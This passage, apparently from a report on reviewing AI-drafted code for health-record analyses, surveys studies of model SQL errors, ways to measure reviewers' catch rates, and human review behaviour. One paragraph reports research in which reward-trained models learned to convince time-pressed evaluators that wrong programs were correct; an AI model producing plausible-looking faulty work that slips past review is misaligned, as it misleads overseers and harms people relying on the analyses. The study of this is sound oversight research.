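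A successful run is weak evidence that a query is correct. The study also tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. At least 94.9% of its final queries ran in each of the six task types, but its average score was 68.4% for the results and only 45.9% for the SQL itself. The results score depends mainly on whether the output has the right columns and plausible values. The SQL score depends on whether the query builds the right cohort and uses the right codes, and one failure on a critical point can bring it to zero. The two scores measure different things, and neither is the share of queries that were correct, but they suggest that many queries produced believable numbers from faulty logic.

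Shen and colleagues analyzed errors in 60 randomly chosen queries from GPT-5-mini, a smaller model of the same date. They classified 54% of the errors as cohort specification and coding, 24% as output format, and 14% as calculation errors such as wrong denominators. (These percentages can't be shares of 60 queries, but they would fit a total of 50 errors.) In the cohort errors, the model typically broadened the cohort by replacing exact codes with a keyword search or loosening the links between tables.

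For example, a keyword search for diagnoses whose description contains "heart failure" will also select patients with the standard diagnosis code for "hypertensive heart disease without heart failure".

The 54% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because, although the errors occurred naturally, GPT-5 graded the queries against a checklist and the researchers analysed its feedback. Also, not all of the cohort errors were silent. The published example, a query for sodium, refers to a column the database doesn't have, which would normally stop the query with an error message.

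Shen and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini the diagnosis codes and column names from the correct answer. On medium-difficulty questions, the score for results rose from 75.6% to 85.9%, but the score for SQL rose only from 36.4% to 41.1%. Even with the right codes, the model often got the rest of the logic wrong.

### Scope drift in daily use

Ziletti and colleagues saw what they call silent scope drift in actual use at Bayer, where a query departs from the intended clinical definition. When the system expanded a list of codes automatically, it could include conditions outside the definition. Other lists looked complete but lacked codes used by the hospitals or insurers in the data. They also warn that an average calculated from a sparsely filled field describes only the patients who have a value, although a reader will probably take it to describe the whole cohort.

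Ziletti and colleagues did not count these cases, but they ran a separate test on recent models, with about 150 questions for each of two database formats. Each question tests for one recognised mistake. One asks for patients with blood glucose above 250 mg/dL in data that mixes two units. A dangerously high result of 20 mmol/L equals about 360 mg/dL, but a query that compares the raw number with 250 will leave the patient out. Another asks for new cases of gout, where a query can wrongly include people who already had it.

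A fixed sequence of steps, with Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.6 Flash writing the SQL, avoided the mistake in about half of the questions. Both are 2026 models. Systems that could inspect the data and revise their queries usually did better:

| Model | Original hospital format | Standardised format |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | 75–83% | 62–84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 72–75% | 57–75% |
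| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 38–54% | 47–61% |

The ranges cover different software set-ups and instructions. Telling the model to criticise its own interpretation and result helped in one set-up but not consistently in the others.

Even the best configuration made the mistake being tested on about one question in six. The questions are deliberately difficult, so this rate doesn't represent everyday use. Ziletti and colleagues cite over 95% agreement with reference queries on routine descriptive questions. However, a query passed if it avoided the one mistake its question was designed to test, even if it had other errors. Language models drafted the questions, the researchers edited them, and language models graded the answers. The two main graders agreed on 82% of answers for one format and 87% for the other, and a third model settled the rest.

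### Too few records or too many

Sorted by their effect on the selected records, the errors look like this:

| Effect | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Over-restrictive | strict inequality at a limit (Claude Sonnet 4.6); missing diagnosis and laboratory codes (Claude Opus 4.1); code lists without codes in actual use (Bayer's system) |
| Over-broad | repeated diagnoses not required, alternatives merged, exclusions dropped (o3); keywords in place of codes (GPT-5-mini); code lists expanded too far (Bayer's system) |
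| Mixed | invented diseases added and real ones left out (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Other | forbidden variable in a formula, follow-up cut into too many rows (Claude Sonnet 4.6); wrong denominators (GPT-5-mini) |

None of these four studies compares the number of over-restrictive errors with the number of over-broad ones, and the partial evidence is mixed. In the eye-disease study, all eight wrong cohorts for the first outcome were too small, but seven of them had the same size and probably the same fault. GPT-5-mini's cohort errors often made the selection too broad, but Shen and colleagues don't give a figure.

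The phenotyping study gives 20 example errors. Judging by the descriptions, about eight would include too many patients and two would wrongly exclude some, while the rest are mixed, unclear or of another kind. The examples are meant to illustrate the categories, and three of the eight concern the same query, so we can't infer from them whether including too many patients or too few is more common.

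All of this evidence comes from health records. There is much more research on AI-written software in general, but it usually classifies errors in other ways. The 2026 version of *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, by Gao, Tahir and colleagues, reviewed 126 studies, the latest from June 2026. It separates, for example, logic errors from type errors and memory errors, and would count a wrong selection condition as a logic error regardless of which records it wrongly included or excluded. Half of the studies used existing public datasets, the most common of which consist of short programming exercises that don't involve selecting patients.

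Gao and colleagues also cite a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers who use language models for code. Most found the errors easy to spot, particularly with an editor that checks code as they type. They had more trouble with misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, such as a patient who is exactly 18.

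## How is a reviewer's catch rate measured?

The catch rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer identifies, so measuring it requires knowing how many errors there were, including the missed ones. A survey of programmers cannot establish that total, because they can report which errors they found hard to spot but not the ones they never noticed. Researchers have four main ways to determine the total. Many of the recent examples test AI reviewers, but the methods work the same way for people.

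### Planting the errors

In the simplest design, the researcher plants the errors herself, and these are called seeded defects. She takes code she believes is correct, makes one change, such as replacing `age >= 18` with `age > 18` in the kidney query, and gives it to a reviewer without saying what she changed. She also hands out unaltered code as a control, to measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct pieces of code that the reviewer rejects. No reviewer should see both versions of the same query, because comparing them would reveal the error.

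Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, built 12 pairs of this kind from short Python exercises. Each of the two packages in a pair contained a program, a formal specification and a computer-checked proof. The proofs passed even in the defective packages, for instance because the specification required less than the exercise did. One of the researchers confirmed every defect and every clean version. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, then audited each of the 24 packages in a separate session, without access to the other package in its pair.

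The model accepted all 12 clean packages and identified 10 of the 12 defects. In the other two sessions, the service ran out of capacity and returned no report. The model found both defects on a second attempt, but Zhai and colleagues kept 10 of 12 as the main result because they had decided beforehand to count a missing answer as a failure.

The catch rate from this design applies only to defects like the planted ones. Kwon (2026) faced this problem in *We Fixed the Scorer First* when testing a model that judged whether claims about code were true. The model rejected every false claim in the first set, but some of those claims mentioned functions or attributes that didn't exist, which is easy to notice without reading the code closely. Kwon then made 12 harder false claims by slightly altering true ones, and the model rejected those too.

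A test for data pipelines would need both over-restrictive and over-broad conditions, since a reviewer may be good at catching one and poor at catching the other. It would also need missing conditions. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a benchmark with 34 such omissions, each made by deleting a known piece from correct code, and 37 untouched controls. The code still runs after some of the deletions.

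Seeding can't show how often errors occur in real drafts, because the researcher chooses how many to insert. Reviewers probably also read more carefully than they do at work when they know they are in a test and perhaps every second script has a defect.

### Comparing natural errors with a reference

A researcher can instead collect code that models wrote, use a reference implementation to identify the wrong pieces, and check which of those the reviewer accepted. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) did this in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* with 90 patches, or small changes to existing code, that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. Every patch had passed a public benchmark's tests. The researchers checked the patches against the official fixes and against stronger tests derived from those fixes, and found that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

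Three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed each patch at three effort settings. They could run the code and write their own tests but couldn't see the official fix or the stronger tests. At high effort, Opus caught 30 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones.

These figures depend on which patches are labeled correct and which wrong. After the reviews, Shen, Zhang and Wang rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11. They relabeled eight "wrong" patches as correct, mostly because the test the patch had failed required a detail that wasn't in the bug report, such as the wording of a message. They relabeled three "correct" patches as wrong because they found an input that the official fix handled and the patch didn't. The same reviews by Opus at high effort had a catch rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of 17% with the old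 labels, and 55% and 6% with the new ones.

Some of the remaining labels are doubtful too. In a model's classification of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases and did not require it in 32. If this is right, some of the reviewers' "misses" were reasonable decisions.

Shen, Zhang and Wang were right to recheck every label. Rechecking only the cases where the reviewer disagrees with the key would make every correction favour the reviewer, and would miss the cases where both are wrong.

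The reference can also contain the same error as the code, as happened with the eye-disease script that Wu and colleagues used. A reviewer's objection to that error would be counted as a false alarm. Something similar may have happened with the Django patches, where most of the 27 false alarms concerned behaviour that the official fix shares.

Unlike seeding, this method tests reviewers on errors that models have actually made. But a hospital that already had a reference implementation for the task would have little need for the AI draft.

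### Reviewing accepted work again

A team without a reference can ask a second expert to judge a sample of the work that its reviewer accepted. The second expert must not know the earlier verdicts, or she may defer to them.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) used this method on claims about medical guidelines, not on code, in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. One model answered 160 cardiology questions, and another checked each claim in the answers against the European guidelines. The researchers gave 300 of the accepted claims to a second AI judge, which disputed 11. Without seeing the models' verdicts, a practising internist then reviewed the 11 disputed claims and 89 chosen at random from the other 289.

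| | Claims in the sample of 300 | Reviewed by the internist | Wrong | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second judge disputed | 11 | 11 | 3 (27.3%) | 3 |
| Second judge agreed | 289 | 89 | 2 (2.2%) | 6.5 |

An estimated 3.2% of the claims were wrong, or about 9.5 in 300 (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). This estimate scales up the internist's counts in the same way as the chart counts in Bhasin and colleagues' example. The unscaled rate, five wrong claims in 100, would be too high because the internist saw all of the disputed claims and less than a third of the others.

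All five errors misplaced a boundary, and none was a fabrication. Two answers gave the threshold for a fast heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another left 130 out of a blood pressure target that includes it. The other two made a recommendation one grade too strong and widened the group of patients who may exercise. A selection condition with `rate >= 175` instead of `rate >= 170` would run normally but miss every patient whose rate is at least 170 and below 175.

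A claim was about twelve times as likely to be wrong when the two AI judges disagreed on it as when they agreed, so an expert with little time should start with the disputed claims. She also needs to check the claims they agreed on, which contained about two thirds of the estimated errors (6.5 of 9.5).

The 3.2% that Masimov and colleagues call a "miss rate" is the share of accepted claims that were wrong. The share of errors that the checking model missed could be far higher, because most of the thousands of claims it examined were correct. The researchers counted 284 genuine errors among the claims it flagged. If 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, it missed about 452 errors. Its catch rate was then roughly 284/(284 + 452), or 39%, assuming that the two counts cover the same set of answers. Given the interval for the 3.2%, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 75%.

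A blind second review gives a catch rate only if someone has also checked the rejected items. The rate also depends on who does the second review, and in this study only one expert did. If she and the first reviewer share a wrong belief, both will miss any error based on it.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate without a reference or a third opinion. Suppose Anna finds 12 errors in a pipeline and Ben finds 10, including 8 that Anna also found. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 errors.

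Ben found 8 of Anna's 12 errors, or two thirds. If he is equally good at finding the errors that Anna missed, then his 10 errors are two thirds of all the errors in the pipeline, and the total is 15. In general:

estimated total = (errors Anna found × errors Ben found) / errors both found = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

One error is probably still in the code. Anna's estimated catch rate is 12/15, or 80%, and Ben's is 10/15, or 67%. Dividing by the 14 errors they found between them would overstate both rates.

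This is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) traces the two-proofreader version to a 1975 suggestion by the mathematician George Pólya. Software engineers began using capture-recapture in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

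With so few errors, the estimate is imprecise. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses the method to count betting markets that two text searches found, gives a common correction for small samples that adds one to each count before dividing and subtracts one at the end. For Anna and Ben this is 13 × 11 / 9 − 1, or 14.9. The usual 95% interval is roughly 12.6 to 17.2, although the true number can't be below the 14 they have already found.

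A worse problem is that two reviewers are rarely independent in the way the formula requires. Suppose the pipeline also contains five errors that neither Anna nor Ben could have found, because the errors come from a ward that files its blood tests under another name. Anna still finds 12 errors, Ben still finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The formula still gives an estimate of 15 errors, but there are actually 20, so the real catch rates are 60% and 50%.

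The estimate can be too low even if the reviewers never confer and each has some chance of finding every error. This happens when some errors are easier to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones. If there are ten easy errors that each reviewer always finds and ten hard ones that each finds one time in five, then on average each finds 12 errors and they share 10.4. That gives an estimate of 12 × 12 / 10.4, or about 14 errors instead of 20.

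Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults because software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimate was substantial.

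Some versions of capture-recapture allow for errors that are harder to find than others. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) compared several models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* and recommend one of this kind, with a "jackknife" estimator. For two reviewers, the estimator's simplest form adds half the errors that only one person found to the total found so far. Anna and Ben found 14 errors, six of which only one of them found, so the estimate rises to 14 + 3 = 17. It still can't account for the five errors from the misnamed blood tests, because they are on neither reviewer's list.

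The estimate can occasionally be too high instead of too low. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested the method on natural defects in requirements documents from a university course, and the estimates were too low after one inspection but too high after two. Underestimating is more dangerous in a safety decision, so it is safer to treat 15 as a minimum and to choose a second reviewer whose knowledge differs from the first one's.

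### What counts as a catch

Suppose a pharmacist rejects the kidney query because she dislikes the limit of 60, but never notices that `age > 18` leaves out the 18-year-olds. She has caught the planted defect if a rejection is enough, but not if she has to name it. The difference matters because the programmer will change the limit and send back a query with the same age test.

Kwon required reviewers to name the planted defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) planted 65 defects in scientific code and checked whether its AI reviewer's rejections were for the planted defect; 44 of 46 were. Shen, Zhang and Wang scored only the verdict, then had models read the 205 rejections of wrong patches. Most named the defect that the failing test had exposed, although no person checked the models' reading. In these two studies,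 it made little difference whether a catch required naming the defect, but that may not hold for a reviewer who rejects a lot of code.

Some cases need a scoring rule set in advance. A reviewer may mention the faulty age test in a comment but approve the query anyway, or say only that "the age logic looks odd". An AI reviewer may return something unreadable, as Sonnet and Haiku did in 15 of their 540 reviews. Shen, Zhang and Wang treated an unreadable verdict as a refusal to accept, which counts as a catch if the patch is wrong and a false alarm if it is correct.

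A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. When Haiku went from low to medium effort, it mostly became more willing to reject patches. It caught 20 of the 55 wrong patches instead of 12, but it also rejected 7 of the 35 correct ones instead of 2. The average of its catch rate and its rate of accepting correct patches rose only from 58.1% to 58.2%.

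### How much a small test can show

Ten catches out of 12 is 83%, but another 12 defects might well have given 8 or 12. Zhai and colleagues report a 95% Wilson interval, which runs from 55% to 95%. The formula is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (10/12), n is the number of defects (12), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A simpler formula taught in introductory courses, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 62% to 104%, but a catch rate cannot exceed 100%. It would also give an interval of zero width for the 12 clean packages that the model accepted, because p(1 − p) is zero when p is 1. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 12 is 76% to 100%.

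If a reviewer misses none of n defects, her true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. A reviewer who misses a share m of defects has a probability of (1 − m)ⁿ of missing none, and this falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. Kwon applies the rule to the 12 altered claims. The model rejected all of them, but it might still miss up to 25% of such claims. To show a catch rate of at least 99%, a reviewer would have to find about 300 defects in a row.

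Both calculations assume that the reviews are independent. Researchers often break this assumption by giving the same few scripts to many reviewers or to the same model several times. If 30 clinicians each read the same four queries, the study has 120 reviews but only four defects, and one unusually easy defect can raise the catch rate for everyone.

Kwon's main result disappeared for this reason. The study planted defects in eight files and ran several versions of an AI review process three times on each file, or 24 reviews per version. A version with one pass named the planted defect in 14 reviews, and a version in which the models went over their own findings a second time named it in 22. A standard test that treats the 24 reviews as independent gives a p-value of 0.017, below the usual threshold of 0.05, meaning that a gap at least this large would be unlikely if the versions were equally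 good.

But the three runs on a file tended to agree. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version, either all three runs found the defect or none did. So Kwon compared the versions file by file:

| | Files |
|---|---|
| Two-pass version found the defect more often | 5 |
| One-pass version found it more often | 0 |
| No difference | 3 |

If the versions were equally good, each of the five differences would have an even chance of favouring either one. The chance that all five favour the same version is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so the result is no longer significant.

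Eight files are too few to tell whether a second pass helps. Kwon calculates that 12 to 25 files would give a good chance of detecting a fairly large advantage, whereas more runs on the same eight would not help. Chance variation between runs was also large. Two sets of first passes with identical prompts found the defect in 15 and 20 of 24 reviews, a bigger gap than the two or three catches that the second pass added within either set.

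A study's analysis can account for repeated reviews of the same error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested whether models found errors planted in research manuscripts, and grouped the reviews by error into 145 groups. A study of human reviewers should also account for differences between people, because ten reviews by one careful epidemiologist provide little evidence about how other epidemiologists would perform.

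### What a pass implies

A user of the code wants to know how likely it is to be defective after passing review. That depends on the catch rate, the false alarm rate, and the share of drafts that were defective before review.

Suppose a reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10% checks 1,000 changes to a pipeline, of which 200 are defective. She stops 120 of the defective changes and passes the other 80. She also rejects 80 of the 800 correct changes and passes 720. Of the 800 changes that pass, 80 are defective. Her review catches most of the defects, but it only halves the chance that a change someone uses is defective, from 20% to 10%.

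*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the relation as a formula:

defective share after a pass = defective share before × (1 − catch rate) / (1 − share rejected)

In the example, 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 10%, of the changes the reviewer passed were defective. If half of all the changes were defective, 31% of those she passed would be, and if only 5% were, about 2% would be. For Opus at high effort, Shen, Zhang and Wang calculate that about 9% of accepted patches would be wrong if 16.7% were wrong beforehand, and 32.5% if half were. A team therefore can't expect the share of defective code among the changes it passes to match the share in someone else's experiment.

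The value of a second reviewer depends on whether she misses the same defects. Suppose she has the same two rates and sees only the changes that the first reviewer passed:

| Review | Defective changes passed | Correct changes passed | Defective share after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One reviewer | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Two reviewers, independent | 32 | 648 | 4.7% |
| Two reviewers, fully correlated | 80 | 720 | 10% |
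| Two reviewers, same misses but independent false alarms | 80 | 648 | 11% |

If the two reviewers are independent, the second catches 60% of the 80 remaining defects and the risk falls by more than half. If they are fully correlated, the second makes the same decision as the first on every change and adds nothing. In the last row, the second reviewer misses the same defects as the first and removes only correct changes, so defective changes make up a slightly larger share of what is left than with one reviewer. Real pairs probably fall somewhere between independence and full correlation, but we can't tell where from the two catch rates alone.

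A team that doesn't know how many of its drafts are defective can sometimes work it out from the share that the reviewer rejects:

defective share before review = (share rejected − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If the reviewer in the example rejected 15% of changes instead of 20%, the estimate would be (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 10% defective. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case where this method fails. An AI judge that checked automated transactions flagged nothing in one batch, and only people checking independently can determine whether the batch was clean or the judge couldn't detect the errors.

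A 10% risk of a defect in each change is serious because a pipeline usually contains many changes. If ten changes have each passed review and their defects are independent, the chance that at least one is defective is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

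## How often do human reviewers catch errors in code?

The reviewer with a 60% catch rate was hypothetical, but people caught about the same share of errors in experiments done before language models wrote code. Newer experiments use code that a model wrote or that is labeled as model-written. Most of them measure things like how long reviewers look at the code or how they rate it, rather than how many errors they catch. The participants were mainly programmers and students, with few clinicians or scientists.

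### Programs and spreadsheets before AI

Basili and Selby compared reading code with running it in the early 1980s (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, 1985). They recruited 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors. The professionals had ten years' experience on average and were mathematicians, physicists and engineers who developed ground software for satellites, somewhat like the scientists who review analysis code today.

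The four short programs in the study contained 34 faults. At least 19 were mistakes that the original programmers had made, and the researchers planted some of the others. Each participant used three techniques:

- In code reading, she worked out what each small part of the program did, built these up into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification.
- In functional testing, she chose inputs from the specification, including values at the limits, and checked whether the program gave the right output.
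- In structural testing, she looked at the code and chose inputs that would run every statement in it.

The professionals found the most faults, and found them fastest, by reading the code, even though it had no comments. In one group of students, reading did as well as functional testing and better than structural testing, and in the other the three techniques did equally well.

Functional testing found more control faults than reading did. In a control fault, the program takes the wrong branch for some inputs, as when a programmer writes `age > 18` instead of `age >= 18`. A reader can easily miss this error, but a test with an age of 18 exposes it. Reading was best at finding interface faults, which arise where one part of a program passes data to another.

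Catch rates are simpler to calculate in spreadsheet experiments, because the researchers planted all the errors. These experiments are also relevant to domain specialists, many of whom write formulas without training as programmers. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues asked 113 MBA students to look for eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet. Panko (2006) reports in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* that participants in this experiment and an earlier one by the same group found about half of the errors. In the earlier experiment, certified accountants did only slightly better than other people. Experienced spreadsheet developers worked faster than novices but found almost exactly the same share of errors.

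Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave a spreadsheet with eight planted errors to 60 undergraduates studying information systems. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors and were overconfident about how well they had done. They then met in groups of three and went through the spreadsheet again. The groups reported 83% of the errors, but they only pooled what their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had caught alone.

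If the students had missed errors independently, the chance that at least one of three would find a given error would have been 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. The groups fell well short of this, and the lost error explains less than one percentage point of the gap. Some errors were presumably hard for nearly everyone, and Panko found that certain types were especially difficult to detect. A third reviewer therefore adds less than the individual catch rates suggest, as in the earlier example of two correlated reviewers.

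Panko (2006) reports that a single inspector catches about 40% of the errors in software, and a whole round of inspection catches 60% to 80%. He attributes the misses to the limits of human attention, not carelessness. Even when people look for spelling mistakes, they catch only 75% to 90% of them.

The students in the 1999 experiment had to keep looking for errors for 45 minutes. Someone who reads a query between two meetings will probably do worse. She may also skip the code and only check whether the results look reasonable. Panko calls this "eyeballing" and cites two studies in which people were poor at noticing even large errors this way.

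### Labels that name AI as the author

The older catch rates might not apply to AI-written code if reviewers treat it with more or less suspicion than human-written code. Several experiments have tested whether they do by changing only the label on a piece of code.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Participants reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before October 2021, and the researchers planted faults in it, such as a wrong variable or expression. They labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw the same passages with no label.

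Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by about 5 seconds (a third) for one passage of six lines and about 15 seconds (60%) for one of 25 lines. There was no meaningful difference for very short passages. The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between pauses, since people make shorter jumps when they read closely. The label didn't change this distance, although many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

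Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on AI-labelled code but didn't scrutinise it more. That may be too pessimistic, because they also cite a study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. They didn't score whether their own participants found the planted faults, so we can't tell whether the extra seconds helped. The label also may not have caused the extra viewing time, because only the labelled version came with the prompt. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, some of them to check the code against it.

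Twelve of the 32 participants said they looked for different things in labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and looked for poor style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Looking for poor style is risky when reviewing selection conditions, because a condition such as `age > 18` can be wrong without any flaw in its style.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 447 engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. Three had two or four planted bugs each, and the fourth had none. The researchers randomly varied whether each piece's listed author had a junior or a very senior job title and whether the author was said to have used AI.

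The mention of AI had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author. On a standardised scale of the author's competence, the estimated effect was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.06. But engineers rated authors with the senior title 0.18 higher on this scale, and they rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it came with the junior title.

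A lower rating doesn't mean that the reviewer found more bugs. Neither label changed the number of comments that engineers left. Some engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through the study.

The seniority effect could still matter in a hospital. An AI-drafted query reaches the reviewer under the name of whoever asked for it. If clinicians behave like these engineers, they may judge the same query more favorably if a senior consultant requested it than if a trainee did.

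In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured reviewers' decisions, which are closer to a catch rate. They asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a suggested revision, either correct or wrong, and to accept or reject it. The revision was labeled as coming from a person or from AI, but the label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions.

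*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies which found that labelling code as machine-written affected how people reviewed it. In a 2020 study by Huang and others, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept changes labelled as machine-written. In a 2024 study by Tang and others, 28 students checked and repaired code that a language model had written. Those who knew the code's source put more effort into some kinds of checking and made better repairs.

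| Study | Meaning of the AI label | What the researchers measured | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and others | a machine wrote the change on its own | acceptance | slightly lower |
| Tang and others | a model wrote the code, which was true | checking and repair | more checking, better repair |
| Khojah and colleagues | a model wrote the passage from this prompt | eye movements | longer looks, same jumps |
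| Butler and colleagues | a human author used AI | ratings and comments | none detected |
| Singh and colleagues | AI suggested the revision | acceptance | none supported |

Some of these results only appear to conflict, because a reviewer can look at a passage for 15 seconds longer and still make the same decision.

Tang's participants may have benefited from the label because it was true. If a model wrote the code, a reviewer who knows this can look for the mistakes models tend to make. In the eye-tracking study, people had written all the code, so the label contained no useful information. Tang's students also had to repair the code, which is difficult without understanding it, but a reviewer can approve code she doesn't understand.

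Familiarity with AI probably matters too. Almost 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues compare them with engineers at a large Chinese technology company, where those who hadn't adopted AI rated colleagues who used it as less competent, while adopters made almost no distinction. The wording of the label also differed, since Huang's described a machine working alone, but at Microsoft a named person had used AI as a tool and remained responsible for the result.

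Some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the label, which was part of a short message describing the change. The researchers didn't ask who had noticed it. In written feedback, engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews with the label and 7 of 236 without it, so at least a few noticed the label. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these explanations matters most.

Reviewers' accounts of their own caution are a poor substitute for these measurements. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Some of this extra caution may not carry over to everyday reviews, since what the eye-tracking participants said did not match their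 eye movements.

### Complex code and convincing code

In the experiment with 385 participants, people accepted wrong revisions more often when the surrounding code was complex. Singh and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that complex code tires people and leaves them unsure, so they rely on the suggestion, which they can accept with one click. Complexity mattered more than whether the label named a person or AI, and the results did not support the idea that the effect of complexity depended on the label.

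This result fits the hospital case quite well, because a clinician who receives a draft query is also deciding whether to accept something ready-made. A phenotyping algorithm with a dozen nested conditions should therefore be riskier to approve than the three-line kidney query, and not only because it has more places for an error. The experiment used ordinary software, though, so it can't be used to estimate a catch rate for SQL.

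AI-written code may also be hard to review because it looks right. In 2024, Wen and colleagues studied models that were rewarded during training for answers people judged to be good. They found that this training made the models better at convincing evaluators, who had limited time, that wrong programs were correct.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose an evaluator rejects a program with an obvious error and approves another with an error she misses. The training then rewards the second program as if it were correct. Over many rounds, the model learns to avoid the errors that people notice but keeps making the ones they miss. The experiment used models from 2024, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

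Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues without new data that a model's faulty code tends to look plausible because the model produces likely text. In Spinellis's account, programmers make mistakes for many reasons, such as slips, misunderstandings or having too much to think about, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a fair chance of spotting them.

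Spinellis also points out that writing code is a test of understanding. A programmer who doesn't understand a system will usually fail when trying to change it, and will find out. A reviewer gets no such warning and may believe she understands a change when she doesn't. Psychologists have found that people commonly overestimate how well they can explain how everyday devices work, and the overconfidence of Panko's students is consistent with this. In Basili and Selby's experiment, however, code readers estimated the share of faults they had found more accurately than testers did. The readers had to write out what the code did and compare it with the specification, which may have shown them what they hadn't understood.

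### Approval rates over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how people review code after they have reviewed many AI drafts, which an hour-long experiment can't show. It used records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Programmers there propose changes to a program by submitting pull requests, and a reviewer can approve a request, comment on it or ask for changes. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

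| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

About half of the reviewers became more approving of AI-written pull requests, and 28% became less so. Approval of AI-written pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. In the same repositories, approval of human-written ones fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers didn't grow more lenient in general.

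Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where reviewers inspect code less carefully after a run of good experiences. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their commenting most. But this is weak evidence of how carefully they read the code, because reviewers usually have less to say about changes they approve than about changes they object to. Comments would therefore fall as approvals rose even if reviewers read every line as carefully as before.

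The AI agents may also have improved during those months, in which case reviewers were right to approve more. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They tried to separate each reviewer's experience from the calendar date, and found that experience predicted approval better. But experience and date are hard to separate within one person's records, because both increase with every review.

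The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. This includes the time a pull request spent waiting, so it doesn't show that people read for longer. A blind second review of changes approved early and late in the period could show whether reviewers missed more errors later on.

### A company that doubled its output

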